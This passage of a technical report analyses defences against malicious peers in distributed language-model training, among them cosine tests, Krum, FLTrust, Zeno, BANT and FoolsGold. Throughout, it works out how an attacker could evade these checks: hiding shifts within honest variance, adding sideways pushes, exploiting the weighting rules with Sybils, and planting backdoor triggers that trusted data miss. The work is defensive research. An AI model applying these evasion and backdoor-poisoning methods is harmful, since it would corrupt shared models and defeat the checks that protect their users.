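A cosine test does well against updates that oppose training. Against a sideways push it does badly. Suppose an attacker trains honestly, then mixes in a direction at right angles to both its own update and the reference, and adjusts the length so that it matches an honest one exactly. If the push makes up a fraction $a$ of the final length, the cosine similarity falls from $c$ to $c\sqrt{1-a^2}$. For an honest similarity of 0.50, this gives:

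| Push as a share of the update's length | Cosine similarity with the reference |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.497 |
| 30% | 0.477 |
| 50% | 0.433 |
| 70% | 0.357 |

The validator could notice a sideways push of 30% only if honest similarities agreed to within a few percent. Backdoors are probably sideways pushes of this kind, because ordinary text hardly affects them.

### Why length reveals so little in a large model

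The model in the previous section assumed that the validator knew which direction to watch, and allowed the attacker $z$ honest spreads along it. A validator that measures only the total length allows far more. Suppose that honest updates deviate from their common mean independently in each of the $p$ parameters, always with the same spread $s_H$. The squared length of this deviation is $p\,s_H^2$ on average, and its standard deviation is $s_H^2\sqrt{2p}$. An attacker who adds a shift of length $d$ to honest work raises the squared length by about $d^2$. To stay within $z$ standard deviations, the attacker needs

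$$d \le \sqrt{z}\,(2p)^{1/4}\,s_H$$

In a model with a billion parameters, an attacker can shift the update by 211 honest spreads and stay within one standard deviation on a size test, or by 366 and stay within three. A validator that knew the direction of the shift and used the same threshold of three standard deviations would limit the attacker to 3 honest spreads. The argument about round length still applies, because the allowed shift is a fixed multiple of $s_H$, but the total over a run is about 120 times larger than if the validator knew the direction.

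Even this estimate overstates what the test can catch, because its assumptions imply that the lengths of honest updates agree to within about 0.002%, and real peers differ more than that. If honest lengths vary by just 1%, the attacker can add a shift equal to 14% of the update's length, or about 4,500 spreads if noise makes up most of the update.

The attacker also doesn't need to keep its own noise. In runs with public storage, it can send the average of the honest updates plus a shift. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the shift can reach almost $\sqrt{p}\,s_H$, or 31,600 spreads, before the update is longer than an honest one.

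### Distances between updates

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) makes a related argument about rules that measure distances between updates. The main example is Krum, which sums the squared distances from each update to its $R - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of attackers it should tolerate, and keeps the update with the smallest sum.

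The distance between two updates can be the same whether they differ slightly in every parameter, as honest updates do because of noise, or enormously in one. With a billion parameters, two honest updates are about 44,700 spreads apart under the same assumptions as before. An attacker can shift a noise-free update by up to 31,600 spreads and still keep it closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to one another, so Krum would tend to choose the attacker's update.

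El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the attacker's leeway grows at least as fast as a root of the number of parameters, which is the square root for Euclidean distance. Their attack exploiting this was highly effective on two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They proposed a rule, Bulyan, that uses Krum to select updates and then, for each parameter, drops the extreme values and averages the rest. They proved that Bulyan reduces the leeway to the order of one over the square root of the number of parameters.

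Trimming each parameter separately removes a huge shift in a single parameter. It has less effect on a shift of half a spread in every parameter, because no single value looks unusual. Over a billion parameters, such a shift has a total length of about 15,800 spreads. Attacks from 2019 and 2020 hide their changes within the variance of honest updates this way, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule that ignores earlier rounds can fully correct for them.

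Keeping only the most central update is also wasteful. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) contrasts rules that use one of $n$ updates with the ideal of using all $n-f$ honest ones. Its remedy builds on multi-Krum, which averages several of the most central updates. More is wasted when peers exchange updates rarely, since each update contains more work. In DiLoCo's main experiment, with eight peers and 500 steps per round, Krum would discard 3,500 of the 4,000 inner steps each round.

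Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, combined rejection and clipping for networks without a server. Each peer drops the neighbours whose models are farthest from its own, until the dropped weight reaches an assumed bound $\delta_{\max}$ on the attackers' share. It then clips the remaining models around its own, to the radius

$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_{\max}}\sum_{j \in S_i} w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}$$

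where $S_i$ is the set of remaining neighbours and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each. This radius is generous. With a bound of 10%, it can reach three times the typical distance between models, so clipping affects only updates well outside the normal range. Yang and Ghaderi reported gains of 3% to 35% over earlier methods in the scenarios they analysed.

### When honest peers fail the test

A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also accuses more honest peers. If the lengths of honest updates follow a normal distribution and the validator rejects updates more than three standard deviations above the mean, an honest update fails 0.135% of the time. DiLoCo's main experiment involved about 1,000 updates, so this threshold would produce one or two false accusations. Covenant-72B had about 6,200 rounds with 17 peers in each, so it would produce around 140. If each accusation led to permanent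 expulsion, there would be twice as many expulsions as the 70 peers known to have contributed. To reduce the expected number of false accusations to one, the validator would have to raise the threshold to about 4.3 standard deviations.

These figures assume a normal distribution. If the validator knows only the mean and variance, the best available guarantee, Cantelli's inequality, is that at most 5% of honest updates lie more than 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. With only about eight peers in a round, the validator also can't estimate the variance accurately.

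Some honest peers also send updates that are predictably unusual. Horoi and colleagues note that DiLoCo peers keep the state of their inner optimizer between rounds. A newcomer starts without that state, so its first update may well differ in size from everyone else's. A validator might want looser limits for newcomers, but an attacker could exploit them by rejoining under a new name.

Rules that replace the average with a central value can fail even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that on some simple training problems with bounded-variance noise, ordinary averaging reaches the optimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) and Krum do not. This holds for any number of honest peers.

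This happens because the middle of a skewed distribution is not its mean. In one of their examples, a distribution with density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$ has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, so a rule that uses the median makes 16% less progress than averaging, however many peers take part. In another, each peer sends +1 or -1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but with an odd number of peers the median and Krum always return +1 or -1.

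Karimireddy and colleagues also showed the effect in training. They gave 16 honest peers an unbalanced version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Each peer computed its gradient from a single image. Rules based on the median and geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common classes, because the model never learned the other eight. Neither the trimmed mean, which averages after dropping the extremes, nor a clipping rule they proposed had this limit.

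They warn that noise in language tasks is typically heavy-tailed, so extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Word frequencies may explain this. A few words make up much of any text, while most words are rare. A rare word can strongly affect some parameters in the few batches that contain it and have almost no effect on them in the others.

This problem gets smaller as rounds get longer. If the steps are independent and their skewness $\gamma$ is finite, the mean and median of a sum of $H$ steps differ by about $\gamma\sigma/6$, regardless of $H$. Honest progress grows in proportion to $H$, so the relative error of a median rule should shrink as $1/H$.

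The coordinate-wise median can still suppress very rare material. Each peer in Covenant-72B processes 12 million tokens per round, so something that occurs once in 50 million tokens would reach only about one peer in five in a given round, although it would occur some 22,000 times in the whole run. If it affected parameters that other text leaves alone, the median update to those parameters would be close to zero in almost every round, and the model would hardly learn it. Compression makes this much worse. If peers send only 16 of every 4,096 values, few entries are nonzero for more than half of the peers, so the median sets nearly every entry to zero.

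A validator with one round of data can't always tell rare honest updates from malicious ones. Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrate this with two cases that produce identical updates. In the first, all peers are honest and a few happen to send a large value. In the second, the honest peers all send zero and a few attackers send that large value. Any rule must give the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. They use this argument to show that no aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below the order of $\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is now the typical distance between honest updates. In a language model, the large value might come from a peer that trained on a rare kind of text or from one that is inserting a backdoor.

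### Testing each layer or chunk separately

More recent work divides the update by layer before testing it. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) note that a whole-model distance gives most weight to the layers with the most parameters, whether or not they matter most. In one small image network they used, a dense layer had roughly ten times as many parameters as a convolutional layer.

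Their method first clips updates to the median length. It then applies a rule such as Krum or Bulyan to each layer separately, using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance. They proved that a rule which meets a standard robustness definition still meets it when applied layer by layer. This definition requires honest updates to be independent draws from the same distribution, so the proof doesn't cover peers with different kinds of data. In tests on four image datasets, with and without attackers, the method was more accurate than the original rules in every scenario, by up to 16%.

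The calculation above suggests that testing layers separately restricts an attacker who changes one layer but helps one who changes them all. Suppose the model has a billion parameters in 100 equal layers, and the validator tolerates one standard deviation per layer. An attacker who changes only one layer can hide a shift of 67 spreads, down from 211 when the whole update is tested at once. But an attacker who spreads the shift evenly can hide 67 in each layer, for a total length of 669. This total grows with the fourth root of the number of layers, so a validator should test the whole update as well. It also needs a stricter threshold, because testing 100 layers for each of 17 peers creates 1,700 chances per round of a false accusation.

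Krum applied to each layer separately may take one layer from one peer and the next from another. This probably matters little after a single step, but after peers have trained separately for hundreds of steps, each peer's layers may have adapted to each other, and the combination might work worse than either peer's model. The image experiments don't settle whether this happens in language models with long rounds.

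*Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Donev, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tested attacks and defences when peers see only part of each update. Each peer sent a third of its parameters to each of its three neighbours. About 19% of the peers were malicious and either planted a backdoor or trained on false labels. On CIFAR-10, clipping to a fixed length reduced the effect of the attacks but lowered the final accuracy, as did a variant that adjusted the limit based on past updates. Sentinel, a defence that filters updates by similarity and then tries them on the peer's own data, preserved accuracy but failed to stop the attacks. Streaming DiLoCo also synchronizes fragments of the model, but its fragments come from all peers at once, so a validator there would have more to compare than Donev's peers did.

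### Rules for Muon-type updates

Muon normalizes the update to each weight matrix. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), peers send a running average of their gradients at every step, and the server combines these averages with a robust rule before applying this normalization. The learning rate then fixes the length of the final step, so a malicious peer can influence the step's direction but not its size.

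The main tests used 25 peers, five of them malicious, to train image models on CIFAR-10 with very unequal data. The aggregation rule averaged peers' messages in pairs and took the geometric median of the results. Under an attack that adapted to the rule, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy on the larger of the two models, compared with 41.3% for the next best of the four update types. Accuracy on the worst class was only 25.1%, so the average over classes hid much of the damage. With eight malicious peers and a simpler attack, accuracy was 69.1% when the honest peers' data were very unequal and 90.1% when they were nearly alike.

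The geometric median, a robust rule, gave no advantage under mild attacks. The plain average matched or beat it in all twelve comparisons that included both. The geometric median did better against an attacker who could query the aggregation rule and choose the most damaging of four forged messages. That attack cut accuracy from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median, and from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing, with the average.

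Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a language model, which makes their work more relevant here than most. It had 38 million parameters and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, over 1,200 rounds. Seven peers were honest and two were malicious. The perplexity per byte (lower is better) was:

| Update type | No attack | Stronger directional attack | Reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
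| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.358 | 2.315 |
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.876 |

Reversed updates at strength 5 had almost no effect on Muon. If strength 5 means five times the honest mean, a plain average of the nine messages would have pointed opposite to the honest mean, so the geometric median must have removed most of the attack. The directional attack did slightly more harm. Most of Muon's advantage over AdamW was present without any attack, and Malinovsky and colleagues describe the difference in damage as small and uncertain.

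These peers exchanged gradients at every step, so the experiment is only weak evidence about pseudo-gradients that cover 30 or 500 steps. When peers run Muon themselves, as in MuLoCo, they do the normalization before sending anything to the validator, so a malicious peer can skip it. However, an honest Muon step has a nearly fixed size in each weight matrix, so a validator that knows the learning rate and $H$ can calculate the longest update that honest training could produce, without comparing peers. Steps that point in different directions partly cancel, so honest updates may be shorter than this limit, by a factor of up to $\sqrt{H}$ if the steps are unrelated. At $H = 30$, an attacker could then send an update about five times as long as an honest one without exceeding the limit, and the limit doesn't constrain the update's direction.

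## What does a trusted reference update add?

The tests in the previous section compare peers with one another, so the baseline can shift if many peers are malicious, or if one malicious peer reads the others' updates before sending its own. A validator can avoid this by doing some training itself on data it trusts. This produces a reference update whose direction and length no peer can influence, so the validator no longer needs most peers to be honest. The reference stops updates that work against training, but it does much less against a peer that trains honestly and adds a malicious component perpendicular to the reference.

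### How FLTrust works

The best-known method of this kind comes from federated learning. In the scheme that Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe in *FLTrust*, the validator holds a small clean dataset, the root dataset, which by default has only 100 examples. Each round has four steps:

1. The validator copies the shared model and trains it on the root dataset with the same procedure as the peers. The resulting change is the trusted reference update $\Delta_0$.
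2. It computes the cosine similarity of each peer's update with $\Delta_0$ and sets negative values to zero. This gives the peer's trust score $s_r$.
3. It rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

$$s_r = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_r,\Delta_0)\big), \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_{r=1}^{R} s_r\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_r\rVert}\,\Delta_r$$

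Suppose the reference is $(5,0)$. Two honest peers send $(4,3)$ and $(6,-8)$, and an attacker sends $(-30,0)$. Their cosines with the reference are 0.8, 0.6 and -1, so the trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Rescaled to length 5, the honest updates become $(4,3)$ and $(3,-4)$, and the result is

$$\frac{0.8\,(4,3) + 0.6\,(3,-4)}{1.4} = (3.57,\ 0)$$

A plain average would have been $(-6.67,-1.67)$, which moves the model backwards. But if the attacker sends $(3,4)$ instead, it scores 0.6, the same as the second honest peer, and the result becomes $(3.4, 1.2)$, so the model drifts in the second direction.

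Cao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on MNIST digits divided unequally among the peers. The full method had an error of 5% to 6% with or without attacks. When they kept negative scores, the error was 28% without any attack and at least 90% with one. When they left out the rescaling, an attack that enlarges malicious updates raised the error to 94%. Shortening long updates without lengthening short ones worked almost as well as the full method, with an error of 6%. A validator can therefore leave short updates as they are, to avoid rewarding peers that do almost no work, while losing little robustness.

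The validator's own update sets the scores and the length but does not enter the average. Adding it with a score of 1 raised the error to 94% under the strongest attack. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%, so the peers' contributions helped even when some were malicious.

### How well it held up

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image tasks, two of them versions of MNIST, and on recognising activities from phone sensors. Most runs had 100 peers, 20% of them malicious, and the attackers knew every honest update and the aggregation rule. Under attacks meant to raise the overall error, FLTrust's error was at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging without attackers. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging without attackers had an error of 16%. FLTrust had 18% without attackers and at most 20% with them, while the coordinate-wise median's error rose from 25%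 to as much as 82%.

Cao and colleagues designed one of the attacks, an adaptive one, specifically against FLTrust. It searches for the set of malicious updates that moves the weighted average furthest against the honest direction. FLTrust withstood this attack with about 40% to 60% of the peers malicious, depending on the task. For the unequal MNIST data, Cao and colleagues report up to 90% in one place and "over 40%" in another, which are hard to reconcile. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

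Their theorem allows any number of malicious peers, but it assumes that the loss is strongly convex (a single bowl-shaped valley), which is not true of neural networks, and that the root dataset and all the peers' data come from the same distribution. The remaining error in the theorem grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 root examples, this factor is over 3,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a language model.

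The theorem and all the experiments also use a single local step per round, so they provide no evidence about rounds of 30 or 500 steps.

### What long rounds cost the validator

To match a pseudo-gradient, the reference also has to cover $H$ steps. If the validator uses batches as large as a peer's, computing the reference takes as much computation as adding one more peer. The table uses the pace of Covenant-72B, where 30 steps processed nearly 12 million tokens in about 20 minutes.

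| | $H = 30$ | $H = 500$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the validator runs per round | 30 | 500 |
| Time per round at Covenant-72B's pace | 20 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Trusted text per round | 12 million tokens | 200 million tokens |
| Steps over a run of 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |

The computation needed for a reference update rises with $H$ in each round, but the total over the run does not, because a run with longer rounds has fewer of them. One reference adds 12.5% to the computation of a run with eight peers, and about 6% to a run with 17. If the validator's hardware matches the peers', the validator finishes when they do, so the run isn't delayed. Repeating one peer's own steps, which a later section covers, takes just as much computation but checks only that peer.

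The need for trusted text may be a bigger obstacle. Over a run as long as Covenant-72B, a reference that never reused text would need more than 70 billion tokens. Reusing a small set is risky when rounds are long. At the batch size of 32 that FLTrust used in most tests, 500 steps would go through 100 root examples 160 times, and the reference update would largely reflect memorisation of those examples. Cao and colleagues suggest that employees could collect clean data by hand, which is practical for 100 labelled digits but not for billions of words. They also warn that data from the internet may already be poisoned. If the organizers supply the peers' text, they can set some aside for the validator, but then they trust the reference's data no more than the peers'.

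*Federated Art Chase* (2026) uses a multi-step reference while training a small image classifier. The validator trains for one epoch of Adam (eight steps) on 1,000 root images. If all the trust scores are zero, the validator applies its own update, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

### Can the validator use a shorter reference?

A validator might hope to save computation by training for only $h$ steps, fewer than the peers' $H$. The model from earlier in this report gives an estimate of what it would lose. If honest peers differ only by chance, the expected cosine between an $h$-step reference and an honest $H$-step update is

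$$\cos \approx \sqrt{c_h\,c_H}, \qquad c_h = \frac{m^2h}{m^2h + S^2}$$

where $m$ is the shared progress per step and $S^2$ the total variance of the noise in one step. Suppose that two honest 500-step updates have a cosine of 0.5. The cosine of an honest update with the reference is then:

| Steps in the reference | Expected cosine with an honest 500-step update |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 |
| 125 | 0.32 |
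| 50 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.03 |

The lower average would not matter by itself, because FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores. But chance overlaps between noisy updates also make the cosine vary. If the noise were spread evenly over only 1,000 directions, the standard deviation would be about 0.03. A one-step reference would then give about one in six honest updates a score of zero, while a 50-step reference would almost never do so.

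A short reference can also point the wrong way, even without noise. Training moves quickly along steep directions of the loss and soon stops there, while it keeps moving along flat ones, so early steps give too much weight to the steep directions. Suppose training starts at the same speed in two directions, but closes 5% of the remaining distance per step in one and 0.05% in the other. A 30-step reference then has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with a noiseless 500-step update, and a one-step reference has 0.75. Real models have far more directions, and their loss surface changes during training, so the similarity could be lower.

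Using smaller batches is probably a better way to save computation than running fewer steps. In this model, a quarter of the batch size over all 500 steps has the same effect on noise as the full batch size over 125 steps, but it follows the whole path. The equivalence is only approximate in practice because AdamW partly rescales its steps to the size of the gradient.

A short reference would also make all the updates too short, because FLTrust rescales them to the reference's length. In the example, a 50-step reference is less than a quarter as long as a 500-step update, so the run would slow down. The validator can instead rescale to the median length of the peers' updates, but it then relies on the peers again.

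Compression causes a similar problem. If a peer sends a random fraction $f$ of its values, the cosine between its message and an uncompressed reference is multiplied by $\sqrt{f}$, while the cosine between two compressed updates is multiplied by $f$. When peers send 16 of 4,096 values, a cosine of 0.5 falls to 0.03 against the reference and to 0.002 between two compressed updates. But rescaling such a sparse update to the reference's full length would make every value in it 16 times larger. This factor is smaller when peers send their largest values, though the validator should still compress the reference before measuring its length.

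### A sideways push still gets through

A sideways push lowers an update's trust score only gradually, just as it did in the cosine test. Suppose one of eight peers is malicious and can choose what share of its update's length to devote to the push. A larger share pushes harder but lowers the update's trust score, so the attacker does best with a share of about 70%. If it starts from ordinary honest work, it can then push the average by 6.5% of one update's length per round. Clipping without a reference allows 12.5%, so the reference roughly halves the push.

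In runs with public storage, the attacker can start from the average of the seven honest updates. This average aligns better with the reference than any single honest update does, and gets a higher score. The table again assumes a cosine of 0.5 between two honest 500-step updates.

| $H$ | Largest push per round, as a share of one update's length | Total push over a run, relative to $H = 500$ |
|---|---|---|
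| 1 | 15% | 28 |
| 30 | 13% | 4.7 |
| 500 | 8% | 1 |

At $H = 1$ and $H = 30$, such an attacker could push further than clipping alone allows, because its score is higher than an honest peer's. Long rounds reduce this advantage because honest updates contain less noise relative to progress. The total push over the run stops falling once shared progress makes up most of an update, because the attacker's allowance then grows in proportion to $H$. These figures assume that all honest peers train on the same kind of text, and no experiment has tested them.

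### When the root data do not match the peers' data

FLTrust's scores depend on how well the root dataset represents what the peers train on. Cao and colleagues measured this by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 means the dataset is balanced. The table shows the final model's error when the peers hold unequal data.

| Share of root data from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
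|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With ten classes, an error of 90% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, a share of 0.8 was enough for the method to ruin training without any attackers. *FoggyTrust* (2026) gives the likely reason: an unrepresentative root dataset can make FLTrust distrust honest peers whose updates differ from the reference. In a language-model run, a root dataset of English web text might give low scores to a peer that trains on code or on another language. If that peer's cosine is 0.1 and the others' is 0.5, its update gets a fifth as much weight as each of theirs in every round. A malicious peer with text like the validator's would get full weight.

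Wen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *FLTG*, try to make the weights less dependent on the root dataset. Their method drops updates whose cosine with the reference is zero or less, as FLTrust does. Among the remaining peers, it picks the one whose update agrees least with the previous round's combined update. Each peer then receives the weight

$$w_r = 1 - \cos(\Delta_r, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the update of that least typical peer. The least typical peer itself gets a weight of zero, and the more a peer resembles it, the less it counts. Finally, the method rescales the updates and averages them.

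In the paper's comparison on a task with similar data among the peers, FLTG reached 92.0% accuracy and FLTrust 35.5% when there were no attackers and the root dataset came entirely from one class. Under an adaptive attack, with 80% of the root dataset from one class, FLTG reached 93.7% and FLTrust 9.8%. But when the whole root dataset came from one class, every attack tested brought both methods down to about 10% to 13%. A skewed root dataset can still determine which updates pass the first filter.

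The weighting also has a weakness that these tests may not have exposed. An attacker who controls two peers may be able to sacrifice one to give the other more weight. Suppose each has a cosine of 0.3 with the honest direction, and they push sideways in opposite directions. One becomes the least typical peer and gets no weight. The other has a cosine of -0.82 with it and gets a weight of 1.82, while an honest peer whose cosine with the honest direction is 0.7 gets only 0.79.

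Other methods keep the root dataset but change who holds it or how the validator uses it. *FL-OA* (2026) argues that needing a clean root dataset makes such methods hard to use in practice, so it has a third party hold the data and help with the audit. This still requires trust, but in the third party. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server takes a reference direction from a root dataset, as in FLTrust, and uses it to modify each update instead of only weighting it.

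Without a root dataset, the validator can only take a reference from the peers. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) uses the coordinate-wise median of the submitted updates. It converts each update's cosine $c$ with the median to a quality score of $(1+c)/2$, which it reduces for unusually long updates. An update orthogonal to the median scores 0.5, whereas FLTrust would give it zero. This penalizes unusual honest peers less, but also malicious orthogonal updates, so the method combines the score with a test on validation data.

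In DFL-Dual, a federated method for networks without a central server, each peer uses its own update as the reference. An honest peer can trust its own update, and it has already run the $H$ steps with the right optimizer, so the reference needs no extra computation. In a DiLoCo run with randomly split text, this reference would be about as good as a separate one from a validator with a full-sized batch. But with clustered text, each peer would favour others whose data resemble its own.

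Letting each peer judge updates by its own reference also conflicts with how DiLoCo works, because all peers must start each round from the same shared model. Peers with different references would compute different averages. They could vote on which updates to accept, but that would again require an honest majority.

### Trial loss

A validator can also skip training altogether and judge each update by its trial loss, the change it makes to the model's error on held data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) introduced such a test in *Zeno*, which they designed for peers that send a gradient at every step. For pseudo-gradients, the score would be

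$$\text{score}_r = f(\theta) - f(\theta - \Delta_r) - \rho\lVert\Delta_r\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the loss on a small batch that the validator draws after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to it. The last term penalizes long updates, with a strength $\rho$ that the validator chooses. Zeno then discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

If there are at most $b$ attackers, Zeno keeps a malicious update in place of an honest one only if the malicious update scores better. This works even when most peers are malicious, as long as one is honest. But the validator has to choose $b$ in advance, and a safe choice wastes work. With eight peers and $b = 4$, it discards half of the updates in every round even if all the peers are honest.

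In the experiments, 20 peers trained an image model on CIFAR-10, and the validator computed its scores from only four images per round. Without attackers, Zeno converged as fast as plain averaging. Xie and colleagues also report that it converged better than the mean, the median and Krum when malicious peers outnumbered honest ones. Very unequal data cause problems for Zeno. In a test in *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022), its accuracy was 15% to 30% lower than that of the paper's own method.

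The computation needed for trial loss does not grow with $H$. The validator computes the loss once for the current model and once for each peer. Each loss takes roughly a third of the work of a training step, so checking 17 peers takes about as much work as six steps with the same batch. A full reference would take 30 or 500 steps, depending on $H$. Lidin and colleagues used a loss score of this kind in Gauntlet, the screening system for the 1.2-billion-parameter run.

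Long rounds do change what the score measures. The squared length of an honest update is 500 to 250,000 times larger after 500 steps than after one, depending on how much of it is noise, while its benefit probably grows at most about 500-fold. A penalty that suits single steps could therefore reject all the useful work in a long round, and the validator would have to retune $\rho$ for every $H$. Noise also does more harm over long rounds because it can raise the loss in steep directions, so an honest update may do badly when the validator tries it alone, even though it would improve the average. An attacker who starts from the average of the honest updates has less noise and may well get the best trial loss.

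### BANT and its guarantee

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues found an error in Zeno's proof (*Trial and Trust*, 2025). Zeno uses one batch to choose the updates, and the proof then treats the same batch as an unbiased measure of the resulting model. The measure is biased because the choice depends on that batch, just as a test overstates how well students know a subject if they were chosen for their marks on it.

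Their own method, BANT, turns the change in trial loss into weights. If $\theta_r$ is the amount by which peer $r$'s update lowers the trial loss, or zero if it raises it, the peer's weight in round $t$ is

$$w_r^{(t)} = (1-\beta)\,w_r^{(t-1)} + \beta\,\frac{\theta_r}{\sum_j \theta_j}$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly old results lose influence. An honest peer that has one bad round keeps some weight, but so does an attacker that behaved well in earlier rounds. BANT therefore leaves out any update that raises the trial loss in the current round, whatever the peer's weight.

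The guarantee requires only one honest peer in each round. For a convex loss, a sufficiently small step size $\gamma$ and honest peers with reasonably similar data, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{4R}{\beta G}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[F_0]}{\gamma T} + 6L\gamma\sigma^2 + 3\delta_1 + 4\zeta(K)$$

Here $G$ of the $R$ peers are honest, $F_0$ is the distance of the starting trial loss from its minimum, $L$ limits how sharply the loss curves, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients, and $\delta_1$ measures how far honest peers' data differ. The last term is the error from judging with only $K$ trial examples, and it shrinks roughly as $1/K$. With one honest peer out of eight, the first term is eight times larger than with eight honest peers. More rounds do not reduce the last two terms. The AutoBANT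 variant, which searches for the weights that minimize the trial loss of the combined update, also has a guarantee for non-convex losses. Molodtsov and colleagues extend the analysis to several local steps per round, where convergence slows in proportion to the length of the round.

The experiments tested the methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, each acting as one peer, over 150 rounds. The trial data were 100 recordings from a separate public dataset. The table shows the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, for detecting one heart condition, atrial fibrillation. Higher is better.

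| Method | No attack | 60% train on false labels | 80% send reversed updates | 40% hide within the normal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, plain averaging | 0.811 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.123 |
| Zeno | 0.787 | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| FLTrust | 0.800 | 0.753 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| BANT | 0.830 | 0.777 | 0.676 | 0.770 |
| SimBANT | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.705 |

SimBANT combines the two kinds of reference. It compares the model's predictions after a peer's update with its predictions after the validator's own update, so it evaluates the peer's update by its effect on predictions rather than by its parameter changes.

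On a small network, BANT took 12% longer per round than plain averaging and FLTrust took 53% longer, although FLTrust's times varied widely. For a validator for a language model, the reference would account for a larger share of the extra work if rounds were long.

FLTrust's results contradict those of Cao and colleagues, who found it robust to far more than 40% malicious peers. FLTrust's formula does not require an honest majority, although Molodtsov and colleagues attribute its failure to relying on one. A poor match between the reference and the hospitals' data may be a better explanation. If an honest update has a negative cosine with the reference, a reversed copy has a positive one, so FLTrust keeps the attackers and drops the honest peers. With only five peers, there are few honest updates to compensate. Neither study tested this explanation, so it is unclear how far the 40% to 60%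 tolerance in the original experiments would apply to a run with few peers and imperfect trusted data.

### Behaviour that the trusted data do not contain

Cosine scores and trial loss both measure an update against the validator's data, so they cannot detect a change that hardly affects the model on those data, such as a good backdoor. Suppose a trigger occurs once in 10 million tokens of ordinary text, and the backdoor adds 10 units of loss to each of the next 20 tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.00002. A trial set of one million tokens would contain the trigger about one time in ten, and even then the validator would have to notice the effect among all the other changes.

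In FLTrust's experiments, the backdoor attack succeeded at most 3% of the time, but the attackers multiplied their updates by the number of peers so that the backdoor would survive averaging. FLTrust's rescaling removes this amplification. The experiments did not test a slow attacker, who would send updates of normal length and rely on many rounds. BANT's guarantee does not cover this case either, because it limits only the gradient of the ordinary training loss.

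This is a practical concern for language models too. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang et al., 2026) reports that a single participant in distributed training could implant a hidden trigger with an 80% success rate and a 7% detection rate.

A validator can widen its coverage by using trial data that includes code, several languages and prompts that test for harmful behaviour, and by keeping the selection secret and changing it every round. This helps against backdoors whose triggers resemble something in the data. But an attacker can choose an arbitrary phrase as the trigger, and there are far more possible phrases than any validator can try.

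## Can similar updates reveal one attacker behind many identities?

An attacker's Sybils, or false identities, usually share an aim, so their updates may resemble one another more than honest updates do. A validator can check for this without trusted data or an honest majority, and the check may catch a backdoor even if the validator would never guess its trigger. FoolsGold, the best-known such method, stopped Sybil attacks in small classification experiments. It fails against a lone attacker, and in a language-model run it could exclude honest peers that train on similar text.

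*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows how Sybils can affect an unprotected run. Ten honest peers, each holding the images of a single digit, trained a one-layer classifier on MNIST digits for 3,000 rounds. One or two Sybils then joined with images of the digit 1 labeled as 7.

| | No Sybils | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s that the model read as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
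| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Only one honest peer held any 1s, so two Sybils outweighed it on that digit. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell by only 1.4 points, so a validator whose test images lacked 1s would have seen little change.

### How FoolsGold works

In each round, the validator does the following:

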